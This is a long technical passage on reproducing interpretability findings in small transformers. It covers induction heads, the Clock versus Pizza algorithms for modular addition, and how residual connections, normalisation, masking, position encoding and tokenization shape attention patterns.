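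To test whether the model needed eight heads to learn, the team kept only one second-layer head active from the start of training. Each head eventually learned the task on its own, but later than the full model did. Someone reproducing the result who guesses too few heads and stops at the published number of steps might therefore find no induction head, although one would have formed with more training. The delay might be different in an ordinary one-head model with embedding size 64, because its head would have dimension 64, while the head in this experiment had dimension 8.

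The model chose between only two labels in sequences of five tokens, so even a weak head could help. The amount of redundancy may differ in longer texts, though Singh and colleagues released analyses of five different initialisations.

### When no single head shows the published pattern

In Singh and colleagues' model, several heads could each do much of the job alone. Heads can also divide a job so that none shows the original pattern. Suppose the original model has one head that gives 0.90 of its attention to the induction target, and the retrained model has three that each give it 0.35. If all four heads copy equally strongly, the three together add slightly more to the target's logit than the original head did, since 3 × 0.35 = 1.05. But all three would fail a test requiring a prefix-matching score above 0.5.

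Small models do spread work across heads. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* describes a task where the model had to read from one of two distances, depending on a token in the prompt. A single head handled both distances. A two-head model was just as accurate, but neither head's average attention pattern accounted for one of the distances. When Cabannes and colleagues trained a model with three layers and two heads per layer, a head in the second layer and a head in the third shared the search for x_t.

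Preliminary work at Anthropic suggests that larger models do the same. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a network to re-express an attention layer of an 18-layer transformer as 100,000 features. Each feature combined the attention patterns of the layer's heads using its own list of weights, called a head-loading vector. When the team restricted every feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This is moderate evidence that the model spreads features over heads, though the team only compared how well the two descriptions fit the layer and didn't intervene on the model.

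A reproducer can apply the same idea to a small model by looking for weights w_h that make a combination of its heads resemble the original pattern A*:

A* ≈ Σ w_h A^h

For an induction head, A* can be the ideal induction pattern. The reproducer should fit the weights on some texts and test them on others, then repeat this with an untrained model for comparison. If one weight is large and the rest are near zero, a single head has the pattern. If several are large and the fit is good, the pattern may be spread across those heads.

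Only ablation can show whether the model uses the combination. If D(G) is the rise in loss from removing a group of heads G, two heads are covering for each other when

D({1, 2}) > D({1}) + D({2})

by more than the seed baseline. A layer of eight heads has 28 pairs and 255 possible groups, few enough to test them all in a small model. Keeping one head at a time then helps to separate duplication from division of labour. A duplicated head performs well alone, as Head 3 did, but a head that does only part of the job does not.

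If the paper omits both the number of heads and their dimension, varying only the number of heads at a fixed embedding size doesn't separate their effects, because the head dimension usually changes too. TransformerLens lets the head dimension be set separately, so a reproducer with embedding size 64 can compare one head of dimension 64, one of dimension 8, eight of dimension 8 and eight of dimension 64. With ten seeds per configuration, that takes 40 runs. If the pattern is blurred in both models with dimension 8 but sharp in the other two, the head dimension is the likely cause. If the pattern is sharp with one head and spread out with eight at both dimensions, the number of heads is the likely cause.

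## A worked case: which algorithm a network learns for modular addition

When Cabannes and colleagues changed the embedding size, some of their models learned a different circuit for the same task. Researchers have examined this possibility closely for modular addition, in which a model receives two whole numbers a and b, both below p, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. When p = 12, as on a clock face, 4 + 11 = 15 leaves a remainder of 3.

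In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the weights and activations of small transformers to work out how they do modular addition. They concluded that the models turn addition into rotation about a circle, and confirmed this by ablating frequencies instead of heads. Other teams have since trained similar networks with different settings and disagree about what the networks learn.

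### Adding numbers as angles

The procedure, now known as the Clock algorithm, places each number a on a circle:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 4 lies at 120°, or (−0.50, 0.87), and 11 lies at 330°, or (0.87, −0.50). The network then combines the coordinates using the angle-addition identities:

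cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = (−0.50)(0.87) − (0.87)(−0.50) = 0

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb = (0.87)(0.87) + (−0.50)(−0.50) ≈ 1

The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, the position of 3. Finally, the output layer takes the dot product of this point with the position of every candidate c, which gives the logit

Q(c) = cos w(a + b − c)

Here 3 scores 1, and its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87. With a larger p, one circle separates the answers poorly. At p = 59, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.994 whatever the frequency. Networks therefore use several frequencies at once. If frequencies 3, 17 and 44 are weighted equally, the right answer scores 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 1.94, because no wrong answer is close to the right one on all three circles.

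The identities require multiplying a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can do this because a head computes its weights from the tokens and then multiplies the value vectors by those weights.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained two one-layer transformers with p = 59. Model B had ordinary learned attention. In Model A, every attention weight was the same constant, so the heads could only add the two tokens' vectors. Both models learned circles, but the team concluded that Model A used them differently, in a way the example of 4 + 11 illustrates.

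1. Place 4 and 11 on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint is (x, y) = (0.18, 0.18), which lies at 45°, half the angle of the answer.
3. Double the angle with absolute values: u = |x| − |y| = 0 and v = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 0.26.
4. Score each candidate by the dot product of (u, v) with its position. The point (0, 0.26) lies at 90°, so 3 wins.

The feed-forward layer can compute the absolute values because its activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The third step uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is exact in this example but not in general. The trained networks combine more terms. For each answer, the possible midpoints lie along a line through the centre of the circle, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which gave the algorithm its name.

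The Pizza logit has an additional factor:

Q(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

This factor is the length of the midpoint vector. It is 0.97 for 1 + 2 but 0.26 for 4 + 11, which has the same answer. It is zero when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 4 and 10 average to the centre, and so do 5 and 11, although their answers are 2 and 4. More circles help, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent for three circles.

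The team also compared the two formulas on single circles. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in Model A's logits, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. This is good evidence about Model A's outputs. Zhong and colleagues chose to define Pizza by its outputs because different internal computations can produce the same extra factor.

### Measuring the difference

To classify many networks automatically, the team defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity takes the gradient of a logit with respect to each input's embedding and computes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. Distance irrelevance, q, is based on the logits of correct answers:

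q = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (constant attention) | 0.994 | 0.17 |
| Model B (learned attention) | 0.334 | 0.85 |
| Ideal Pizza, from the formulas | 1 | 0 |
| Ideal Clock, from the formulas | 0 | undefined |

The last two rows show the limits of both measures. In the Clock formula, the cosine between the gradients is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs, so Model B's 0.334 is noticeably higher than an ideal Clock's average. An ideal Clock also gives every correct answer the same logit, so q is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero. A high q in a real network therefore shows that the Pizza pattern is absent but doesn't establish that the network uses the Clock.

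Gradient symmetricity has a different weakness. Any network that adds the two embeddings before doing anything else has identical gradients for both, whatever it computes next. Model A comes close to this by design, apart from its residual connection, so its score of 0.994 mostly reflects its architecture. Zhong and colleagues use a high value only to rule out the Clock, which is reasonable.

### Where each algorithm appeared

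The team moved gradually between the two architectures with a parameter α, the attention rate. If M is a head's learned attention pattern and J a matrix of ones, the modified head uses

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Someone reproducing the result could easily get J wrong. Each row of M sums to 1, but with two tokens each row of J sums to 2. If they read "uniform attention" and set both weights to 0.5, their head outputs would be half as large as the original's at the start of training.

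With one layer and an embedding size of 128, low attention rates produced Pizza and high rates produced Clock, with a clear transition. When the team varied the embedding size from 32 to 512, wider models needed a higher attention rate to learn Clock. At an embedding size of 1,024, they got a Pizza model with fully learned attention after several tries (gradient symmetricity 0.995, distance irrelevance 0.156). They suggest that width makes the feed-forward layer more capable while each attention weight remains a single number. But every model had four heads and a feed-forward layer four times as wide as the embedding, so head dimension and the number of hidden units grew with embedding size, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

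The plotted transition between the two algorithms covers only networks that reached 100 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs and had clearly circular embeddings. Among networks with that accuracy, 34 per cent of those with one layer passed the circularity test, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The plot therefore leaves out most of the trained networks. Zhong and colleagues report that some of these have embeddings that form lines or more complicated curves.

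Training time matters as well. In one model with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually disappeared, so someone who stopped training too soon could have classified the model as Pizza.

Constant attention doesn't guarantee Pizza either. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained a simpler network with constant attention, two-dimensional embeddings and p = 17, using 100 initialisations at each of several strengths of weight decay. As weight decay increased, the number of networks that formed circles rose from none to 18 out of 100, and he found that these networks used the Pizza algorithm. The others arranged the numbers in more or less perfect grids. Two dimensions can hold only one circle, so even the circular networks' accuracy on unseen pairs stayed well below 100 per cent. Pizza could therefore be reproduced in a much smaller network than Zhong's,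 but someone who guessed a low weight decay might never have seen it.

### What recurs on other tasks

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two elements. The reorderings of a list form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the account of modular addition to groups in general. In their algorithm, the network assigns each element a matrix and combines elements by multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations around the circle. They found that networks with different architectures used circuits from this family, but the networks varied in which of these circuits they learned and in what order.

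If the original network used frequencies 3 and 17 and a reproduction used 5 and 21, the reproduction would match the finding about the family but not the particular frequencies. Even the finding about the family has been challenged. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different kind of circuit.

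### The case for one abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argued in May 2025 that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one strategy, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem reduces arithmetic with a large modulus to arithmetic with smaller ones. For 4 + 11 with p = 12, the remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 2, which add to 0 modulo 3. The remainders after division by 4 are 0 and 3, which add to 3 modulo 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with remainders 0 and 3 is 3, so 4 + 11 equals 3 modulo 12.

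A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use. In the proposed approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and the overlap between several sets identifies the answer. For a simplified model with randomly chosen frequencies, the team proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus p is enough to keep the scores of wrong answers well below that of the correct one. In networks with trainable embeddings, the number of learned frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus grew into the thousands.

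They also examined individual neurons. In the first feed-forward layer, most neurons computed something close to

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

before ReLU, where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. The team tested this by replacing neurons with fitted waves and measuring accuracy again, with ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. Across a large part of that range, the networks kept 100 per cent accuracy. In the later layers of deeper transformers, the replacement worked only when the fit also included waves in a + b.

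This is broad evidence that the networks are built from periodic functions, but weaker support for the analogy with the theorem. The proof that neurons pick out sets of nearby numbers applies to any neuron that computes such a function, as the team acknowledges, so any network made of periodic neurons would fit the analogy. The strategy also allows more variety than the word "universal" suggests, since networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned about p/2 frequencies instead of a handful.

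The May 2025 claim doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues' result. McCracken and colleagues say that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could carry out the strategy they describe. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) had already noted that many circuits can implement one algorithm.

### The case for one representation

In December 2025 several of the same researchers made a stronger claim. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that constant and learned attention lead to equivalent internal representations, and that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it doesn't occur naturally.

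Their argument starts from the neuron formula above. If the two shifts are equal, it becomes

N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The neuron then depends on a and b only through the sum of their positions on the circle. A group of such neurons traces out a filled disc, as expected for Pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the group keeps the two positions separate and traces out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. If attention had already computed the position of a + b, as in the Clock, the neurons would trace out an empty circle.

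The team downloaded Model A and Model B and analysed a group of neurons with the same frequency in each. Both groups formed a disc. They then trained 703 networks of four types (their appendix gives 703 of each type) and recorded the inputs that activated each neuron most strongly. With equal shifts, activation should peak where a = b, and in both kinds of transformer the peaks clustered near that line. The team then compared the distributions of these inputs using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.034 between constant and learned attention, and 0.172 between learned attention and a network that received the embeddings side by side instead of added together.

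The team also recalculated Zhong's two measures, using every combination of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity. The ranges for constant and learned attention overlapped, so neither measure always separates the architectures. The distance between the two architectures' distributions was 0.208 for distance irrelevance and 0.775 for gradient symmetricity. The team labels the latter a very strong difference in the paper's table, but describes the architectures as very close under all metrics when discussing the results, which is hard to reconcile with 0.775.

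The new networks also differed noticeably from the old ones. The first column below comes from *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), which reused the 2023 settings for a different task.

| Setting | Nanda and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 113 | 59 | 59 |
| Share of pairs used for training | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Batch size | all training pairs | all training pairs | 59 |
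| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00075 learned, 0.00025 constant |
| Weight decay | 1 | 2 | 0.000025 learned, 0.000001 constant |
| Feed-forward units | 512 | 512 by default | 1,024 (512 in one appendix) |

The weight-decay figures aren't directly comparable, because the December study describes a penalty used with Adam rather than AdamW's separate decay step. So many settings changed that we can't tell from the new networks whether Zhong's transition would reappear under the original settings. The strongest evidence against the Clock comes from Model B, because Zhong and colleagues had classified those same weights, but Model B is a single network.

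### Networks or descriptions

Part of the dispute is about what "Clock" means. Zhong and colleagues treated multiplication by attention as crucial to it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* gives a looser account of the 2023 finding, in which the attention and feed-forward layers together compute the position of a + b. A disc at the input to the feed-forward layer contradicts the stricter version but not the looser one, because the feed-forward layer can still finish the calculation. Recent papers still use the name. For example, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) says that the standard model uses the Clock, and describes both layers as combining the coordinates.

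A factual disagreement remains about how much attention contributes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in the learned-attention model also responded to a + b directly, and they describe attention as a weak source of non-linearity. This small contribution might explain how Model B can have a Pizza-like disc inside and still produce logits without the Pizza pattern, though nobody has shown that it does. One could test how much attention matters by fixing Model B's attention weights at their averages over all inputs. Accuracy should collapse if attention supplies the essential multiplication, but largely survive if the feed-forward layer does most of the computation.

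On current evidence, the two architectures share a strategy and probably much of the representation that enters the feed-forward layer. They still differ, on average, in how their outputs depend on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues were right that the settings have a measurable effect, but "qualitatively different algorithms" may be too strong a description of networks whose neurons look so similar.

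Nguyen's work shows how a choice in the analysis can make networks appear to differ. Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. Nguyen kept Nanda's architecture and training settings and changed only the task. For the analysis, Nguyen relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it, which turns multiplication into addition. With p = 7 and base 3, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7. With the numbers in their original order, none of the network's 512 feed-forward neurons had a single dominant frequency. After relabelling, 496 neurons in the same network did, and its embeddings had only four main frequencies.

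Nguyen calls the mechanism universal but found it in only about 80 per cent of seeds, and does not report the number of seeds tried. At that rate, about one in five retrained models would lack the mechanism even if every setting were correct.

### Which settings to match

The answer depends on the level of the claim, as it did for induction heads, so a reproducer can work out which missing settings matter before guessing any of their values.

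| Claim | Settings to match | What can probably differ |
|---|---|---|
| The attention pattern looks a certain way | learned or constant attention, input format, number of heads, and the training settings that shape the weights | very little |
| The network uses Clock or Pizza | attention rate, embedding size, depth, whether embeddings are added or placed side by side, weight decay, length of training | the particular frequencies |
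| The network combines a few periodic features | the task, a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer, enough training to handle unseen pairs | attention rate, modulus, width, optimiser |

Even the input format can affect the attention pattern. Nanda's model takes a, b and an equals sign as input and outputs its answer at the equals sign, so its attention pattern has a third row that a two-token model lacks. Zhong and colleagues found very similar results for Clock and Pizza when they added an equals sign, so leaving the input format out of a paper is much less serious for a claim about the circuit than for one about the attention pattern.

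For the circuit, the settings need the most care near the transition, where a modest error in the embedding size could change the classification. Reporting gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance as numbers also helps there, because the classification can depend on the threshold. Zhong and colleagues give 0.4 as the usual boundary between Pizza and Clock for distance irrelevance, but they used 0.6 when they drew the transition line. A retrained model that scores 0.5 would be classified as Clock under the first threshold and Pizza under the second.

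## Setting residual connections, normalisation, masking and position encoding

Zhong and colleagues got a network of the same size to learn a different algorithm for modular addition by holding its attention weights constant. Other architectural choices can matter as much, but papers often don't report them because they are common to most transformers.

### What a layer passes on

Write x(i) for the stream vector at position i and M_h for the product of head h's W_V and W_O. With a residual connection, an attention layer computes

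x′(i) = x(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A^h(i, j) x(j) M_h

Without one, it computes

x′(i) = Σ_h Σ_j A^h(i, j) x(j) M_h

The residual connection carries the current token forward regardless of where the heads attend. Without it, the second layer receives only what the first-layer heads copied. In "red fox saw red", induction needs "red" for the key and "fox" for the value at position 2, and "red" for the query at position 4. A two-layer construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) stores such information in separate blocks of the vector. The residual connection preserves the current token in one block, and the heads write information from earlier tokens into other blocks.

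Suppose the first layer has a single head and no residual connection. If the head reads only the previous token, position 4 holds "saw", and the model has lost the word it should continue from. If the head reads only its own position, the second layer has no more information than a one-layer model would. The head could split its attention, say 0.6 on its own position and 0.4 on the one before, but it applies the same M_h to both tokens, so both end up in the same subspace. The table shows how well each position then matches the query from position 4, if each word matches only itself.

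| Position | What it holds | Match with 0.6 red + 0.4 saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.6 fox + 0.4 red | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.6 saw + 0.4 fox | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.6 red + 0.4 saw | 0.52 |

Position 2, the target, ties with position 3 and scores lower than both copies of "red". No other split breaks the tie, because both scores are the product of the same two shares. Weights that favour particular words could break it for some sentences but would get others wrong. Copying also conflicts with matching, because finding position 2 requires "red" to be the stronger part of that position's vector, while copying "fox" from it requires "fox" to be stronger.

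A second head in the first layer removes the conflict. In one head, each position can attend to itself, which replaces the missing residual connection, while the other head copies the previous token into a different subspace. The first head's attention pattern would appear as a bright main diagonal when plotted. The replacement is only partial, because a head of dimension 8 passes on eight numbers rather than the whole vector.

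The residual connection also lets information bypass the heads. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, write the output of a transformer without residual connections as a sum over every choice of one head per layer, which gives H² routes from input to output in a model with two layers of H heads. With residual connections, a route can skip either or both layers, so there are (H + 1)² routes. Removing the residual connections from a two-layer model with one head per layer therefore reduces the number of routes from four to one, and even a simple rule about which word follows which has to pass through both heads.

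This derivation assumes that the first-layer head splits its attention the same way everywhere and that content alone decides the second layer's scores, so a one-head model without residual connections might still learn induction by using position information. Nobody appears to have published the attention patterns of a two-layer induction model trained without residual connections. A test would take only 40 runs, comparing models with one or two first-layer heads, with and without the connection, at ten seeds each. If the derivation is right, only the one-head model without the connection should be unable to learn induction, and the two-head model without it should have a head that attends along the main diagonal.

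### Experiments that remove the connection

Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, removed the residual connections around attention and around the feed-forward layers separately. The smaller models had six layers and about 10 million parameters, and learned to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Babariya's two implementations gave the following validation losses.

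| Residual connections kept | First implementation | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.475 | 1.499 |
| Around attention only | 3.353 | 1.580 |
| Around feed-forward layers only | 3.348 | 3.350 |
| Neither | 3.352 | 3.356 |

Removing the residual connection around attention ruined the model in both. The resulting 3.35 is worse than the 2.49 reached in another of Babariya's experiments, which kept that connection but restricted every head to its own position, so the models could see only the current character. The models without the connection therefore made worse use of their input than a model that sees one character. Their heads could have substituted for the connection by attending to their own positions, but training didn't find that solution.

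That looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what the model can represent. A residual connection adds an identity term to each layer's derivative, so the training signal reaches early layers even when the heads pass little of it back. In the first implementation, the recorded first-layer gradient rounded to zero from step 300 onwards whenever either residual connection was missing. A two-layer model may do better because the signal passes through fewer layers.

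The feed-forward layers are probably less affected by losing their residual connections because they work on one position at a time and can pass on their own input. With ReLU units, this takes two hidden units per dimension, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and these layers usually have four. But *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) proves that a ReLU layer can absorb its residual connection exactly, without being widened, only when its weights meet a special condition.

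The disagreement in the table's second row is a failed reproduction. An intermediate attempt on different hardware gave 2.591 ± 0.544, and eight controlled seeds later gave 1.580 ± 0.003. The two implementations differed in several ways, including whether the embedding and unembedding shared weights. Babariya notes that the first one drew new validation batches at every check, which could hide slow progress, but doesn't claim to have found the cause. Noisy measurement seems unlikely to produce a gap of 1.77. One implementation also kept the learning rate constant while the other lowered it during training, and I would test that difference first.

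Residual connections can also affect how much results vary between seeds, so a seed baseline measured with one arrangement of connections can't be used for another. In models with 124 million parameters, five seeds with residual connections around both the attention and feed-forward layers had a standard deviation of 0.012. Without the connection around the feed-forward layers, the standard deviation was 0.355, about thirty times larger.

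Without residual connections, deep models also suffer from rank collapse. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of vectors, and repeated averaging makes positions alike. If position 1 attends only to itself and position 2 splits its attention evenly between the two, the difference between them halves at every layer. A quarter is left after two layers and about 0.0002 after twelve. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) removed the residual connections from three well-known language models and found rapid collapse. Those models had been trained with the connections, so the test doesn't show what they would have learned without them. In a two-layer model, averaging leaves much of the difference intact, so the lost token is probably the greater problem.

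Researchers can train deep models without the residual connection if they make other changes. He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, tried replacing each attention matrix A with αI + βA, where I is the identity and training starts from α = 1 and β = 0, so each position at first attends only to itself, much like the substitute head above. Their main method adjusts attention so that positions stay distinct, and matched the training loss of standard models after about five times as many steps. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained 24-layer models with special initial weights, optimisers and attention scaling, and these models performed slightly worse. A paper on a deep model without the connection would probably describe measures like these, so if a paper on a deep model mentions none,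 the reproducer should assume the connection was there.

The residual connection can also be weakened instead of removed. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) multiplied it by a factor α in 12-layer models. Setting α to zero made training worse, but weakening the connection in the first layer alone improved validation loss.

### Smeared keys and induction in one layer

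Removing a connection can prevent induction, and adding one can make it possible in a single layer. Olsson and colleagues gave each head one extra trainable number, α_h, which a function σ turns into a share between 0 and 1. The head then blends each key with the key before it:

k′(j) = σ(α_h) k(j) + (1 − σ(α_h)) k(j − 1)

They called these smeared keys. The first token's key and all the values are unchanged. Take "the red fox saw red", with the current token's share of each blended key set to 0.2, and assume again that each word matches only itself. The query from the last "red" scores 0.8 at "fox" and 0.2 at each "red", so the head attends to "fox", whose value still contains only "fox". Because only the keys are blended, the head can match on one token and copy the next.

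Olsson and colleagues otherwise built and trained these models exactly like their standard ones. The one-layer model with smeared keys learned from context, which standard one-layer models had not done, and the two-layer model began to do so earlier in training than usual. With 12 heads per layer, the change added only 12 parameters to each layer, so extra capacity can't plausibly explain the result. The standard one-layer models had lacked only the preceding token in their keys, and the team had predicted the effect of adding it.

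Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, using a related change that blends both keys and values. Their one-layer model learned induction over 8,000 tokens perfectly, and faster than a standard two-layer model. The standard one-layer model struggled, although a large enough one might manage in principle. The change made no difference on another task, memorising which token follows a given pair, so a general improvement in learning is a less likely explanation for the induction result. They also proved that one head with this change can represent an idealised induction head exactly, using half the width of a known two-layer construction.

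Anyone who finds an induction head in a one-layer model should therefore check whether the code shifts keys by one position. A two-layer model with smeared keys may have no previous-token head, since the induction head doesn't need one.

Subtler changes may affect where heads form. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model that computes keys and values from one shared, compressed vector. All five induction heads it detected were in layer 12, whereas previous-token heads appeared in layers 1 to 5. The paper hypothesises that the shared vector causes induction heads to form in the same layer, but the standard models it cites for comparison are the 2022 ones, which also differed in many other ways.

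### Normalisation and feed-forward layers

Most recent transformers normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward sub-layer F, computing x + F(norm(x)). The original transformer normalised after the addition, computing norm(x + F(x)).

Normalising the input stops the length of the stream vectors from affecting attention. Without it, doubling every vector doubles the queries and the keys and so quadruples the scores. In the worked row from the first section, scores of 1, 3, 0 and 1 would become 4, 12, 0 and 4, and the weight on "fox" would rise from 0.76 to above 0.99. Ji and colleagues prove, for an idealised network without normalisation, that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth if the network has residual connections and shrinks exponentially if it doesn't. If a retrained model's patterns get sharper from layer to layer and the published ones don't, missing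 normalisation is a likely cause. Training can adjust the weights to compensate, so the patterns alone can't confirm whether normalisation is missing.

Where normalisation is placed matters more in deep models. He et al. found that attention-only transformers with normalisation after the addition suffered rank collapse at large depths despite their residual connections. Normalising after the addition also rescales the outputs of all earlier layers, so the residual stream is no longer a plain sum of them. Anyone comparing heads by multiplying their weight matrices has to account for this rescaling.

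Feed-forward layers can't move information between positions, so they affect attention patterns only by changing what later heads read. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in small models with and without these layers. Guessing wrongly whether a model had them should therefore not make induction disappear, though it may change how much the model depends on it. A wrong guess would matter more for the iteration heads that Cabannes and colleagues studied, because those rely on a feed-forward layer to subtract positions. Without that layer, the model would need another method, and the diagonal in the second head's attention pattern might be missing.

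### Causal and two-way attention

A causal mask sets the upper right half of an attention pattern to zero, so any weight there in a published heat map shows that the model used two-way attention. The mask can also change which algorithm a model learns.

In early 2023 Qi and Zhong trained one-layer, one-head attention-only models to sort short lists of digits. Their causal model read ten digits and then wrote the sorted list one digit at a time. It sorted 98.6 per cent of random lists correctly and 96.8 per cent of a harder set. Their two-way model produced the whole list at once, with one output at each input position. It made no errors in initial testing and failed on only two of a million more lists.

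The patterns differed as well. When no number occurred twice, a causal model attended to the numbers greater than the one it had just written, with most weight on the smallest. The two-way model attended almost evenly to the digits 0 to 8. To find the item with k others before it in the sorted list, it gave each candidate x a score close to

(k + ½)x − Σ max(0, x − a_i)

where the sum runs over the inputs a_i. For the inputs 3 and 8 with k = 1, candidate 3 scores 4.5, 8 scores 7 and 9 scores 6.5, so 8 wins. Even attention supplies the sum, and growing attention to the start token supplies the larger multiple of x that later places need.

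The input format changed along with the mask, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask. Qi and Zhong's follow-up test is more informative. They suspected that the causal model got stuck between the two methods because its queries included the digit it had just written, which would make the first method easy to start learning but hard to get right when digits repeat. When they gave it a query that left out that digit, accuracy rose to 100 per cent with the causal mask still in place. The extra information in the queries seems to have caused the lower accuracy, and someone who reproduces the mask but not the input format could get a different algorithm.

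Some masks also limit how far back a head can attend. The loss of Babariya's models fell from 2.49 to 1.57 when each head could attend to one previous character as well as its own, and it stayed about that low with windows of up to 64 characters. A wrong window size may therefore not show up in the loss, even though a narrow window would stop a head from attending directly to a distant match.

### Where position information enters

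Position vectors can enter a model in two places. If the model adds a vector p(i) to each embedding, then queries, keys and values all contain it:

q(i) = (x(i) + p(i)) W_Q, k(j) = (x(j) + p(j)) W_K, v(j) = (x(j) + p(j)) W_V

If a model adds position embeddings only when computing queries and keys, the value is v(j) = x(j) W_V, with no position term. Heads can still attend by position, but they can't copy a position into the residual stream for a later head to use, which rules out the second induction mechanism seen in GPT-2. Rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys, also keeps positions out of the values.

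The two designs can produce the same induction pattern, so a reproducer who has the original weights but unclear code needs a different test. The reproducer can feed the model one token repeated many times and compare the residual stream across positions. If position enters only through queries and keys, all the values in the first layer are identical, so any weighted average of them is the same, and the stream stays identical across positions in every layer. If the model adds position to the embeddings, the stream differs between positions from the start.

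The choice of position encoding interacts with the residual connection. Without that connection, positions added to the embeddings reach the second layer only to the extent that first-layer heads copy them. A model that adds position to the queries and keys of every layer doesn't have this problem. Someone who guesses both settings should therefore test them together.

An exact parameter count in the paper can rule out some guesses. The two-layer model from the earlier example, with embedding size 32 and 26 letters, has 9,856 parameters before any of these additions.

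| Setting | Parameters added |
|---|---|
| Residual connections | 0 |
| Layer normalisation before each attention layer and before the unembedding | 192 |
| Feed-forward layers four times as wide as the embedding, with biases | 16,704 |
| Causal mask | 0 |
| Smeared keys with four heads per layer | 8 |
| Learned position vectors for 24 tokens | 768 |
| Sine-wave or rotary positions | 0 |

A reported total of 10,048 parameters would suggest that the model uses normalisation, but "about 10,000" fits a model with or without it. A parameter count can't show whether a residual connection is missing. The best clue in a published figure may be a first-layer head that attends to its own position, but this is weak evidence because a head can do the same in a model that has the connection.

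## Choosing the tokenizer and the training data

An exact parameter count can help establish how many tokens a vocabulary has, but not which text each token stands for. Researchers need both to compare attention patterns, because each row and column of a pattern corresponds to one token. If the original tokenizer split text into letters and the new one splits it into pieces of words, the two models' patterns for the same sentence have different sizes and can't be compared cell by cell.

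### One sentence, three tokenizers

A character tokenizer turns the sentence "Mr Tarkov met Mrs Tarkov" into 24 tokens, including the spaces. A subword tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rare ones, so it might produce "Mr", "Tar", "kov", "met", "Mrs", "Tar" and "kov", with each space attached to the word after it. A word tokenizer produces five tokens.

| | Characters | Subwords | Words |
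|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 24 | 7 | 5 |
| Cells that a causal model can fill in the pattern | 300 | 28 | 15 |
| Tokens that repeat an earlier one | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance from the end of the second "Tar" back to what followed the first | 14 | 3 | no such position |
| Earlier copies of the token just read | 3 | 1 | no such position |

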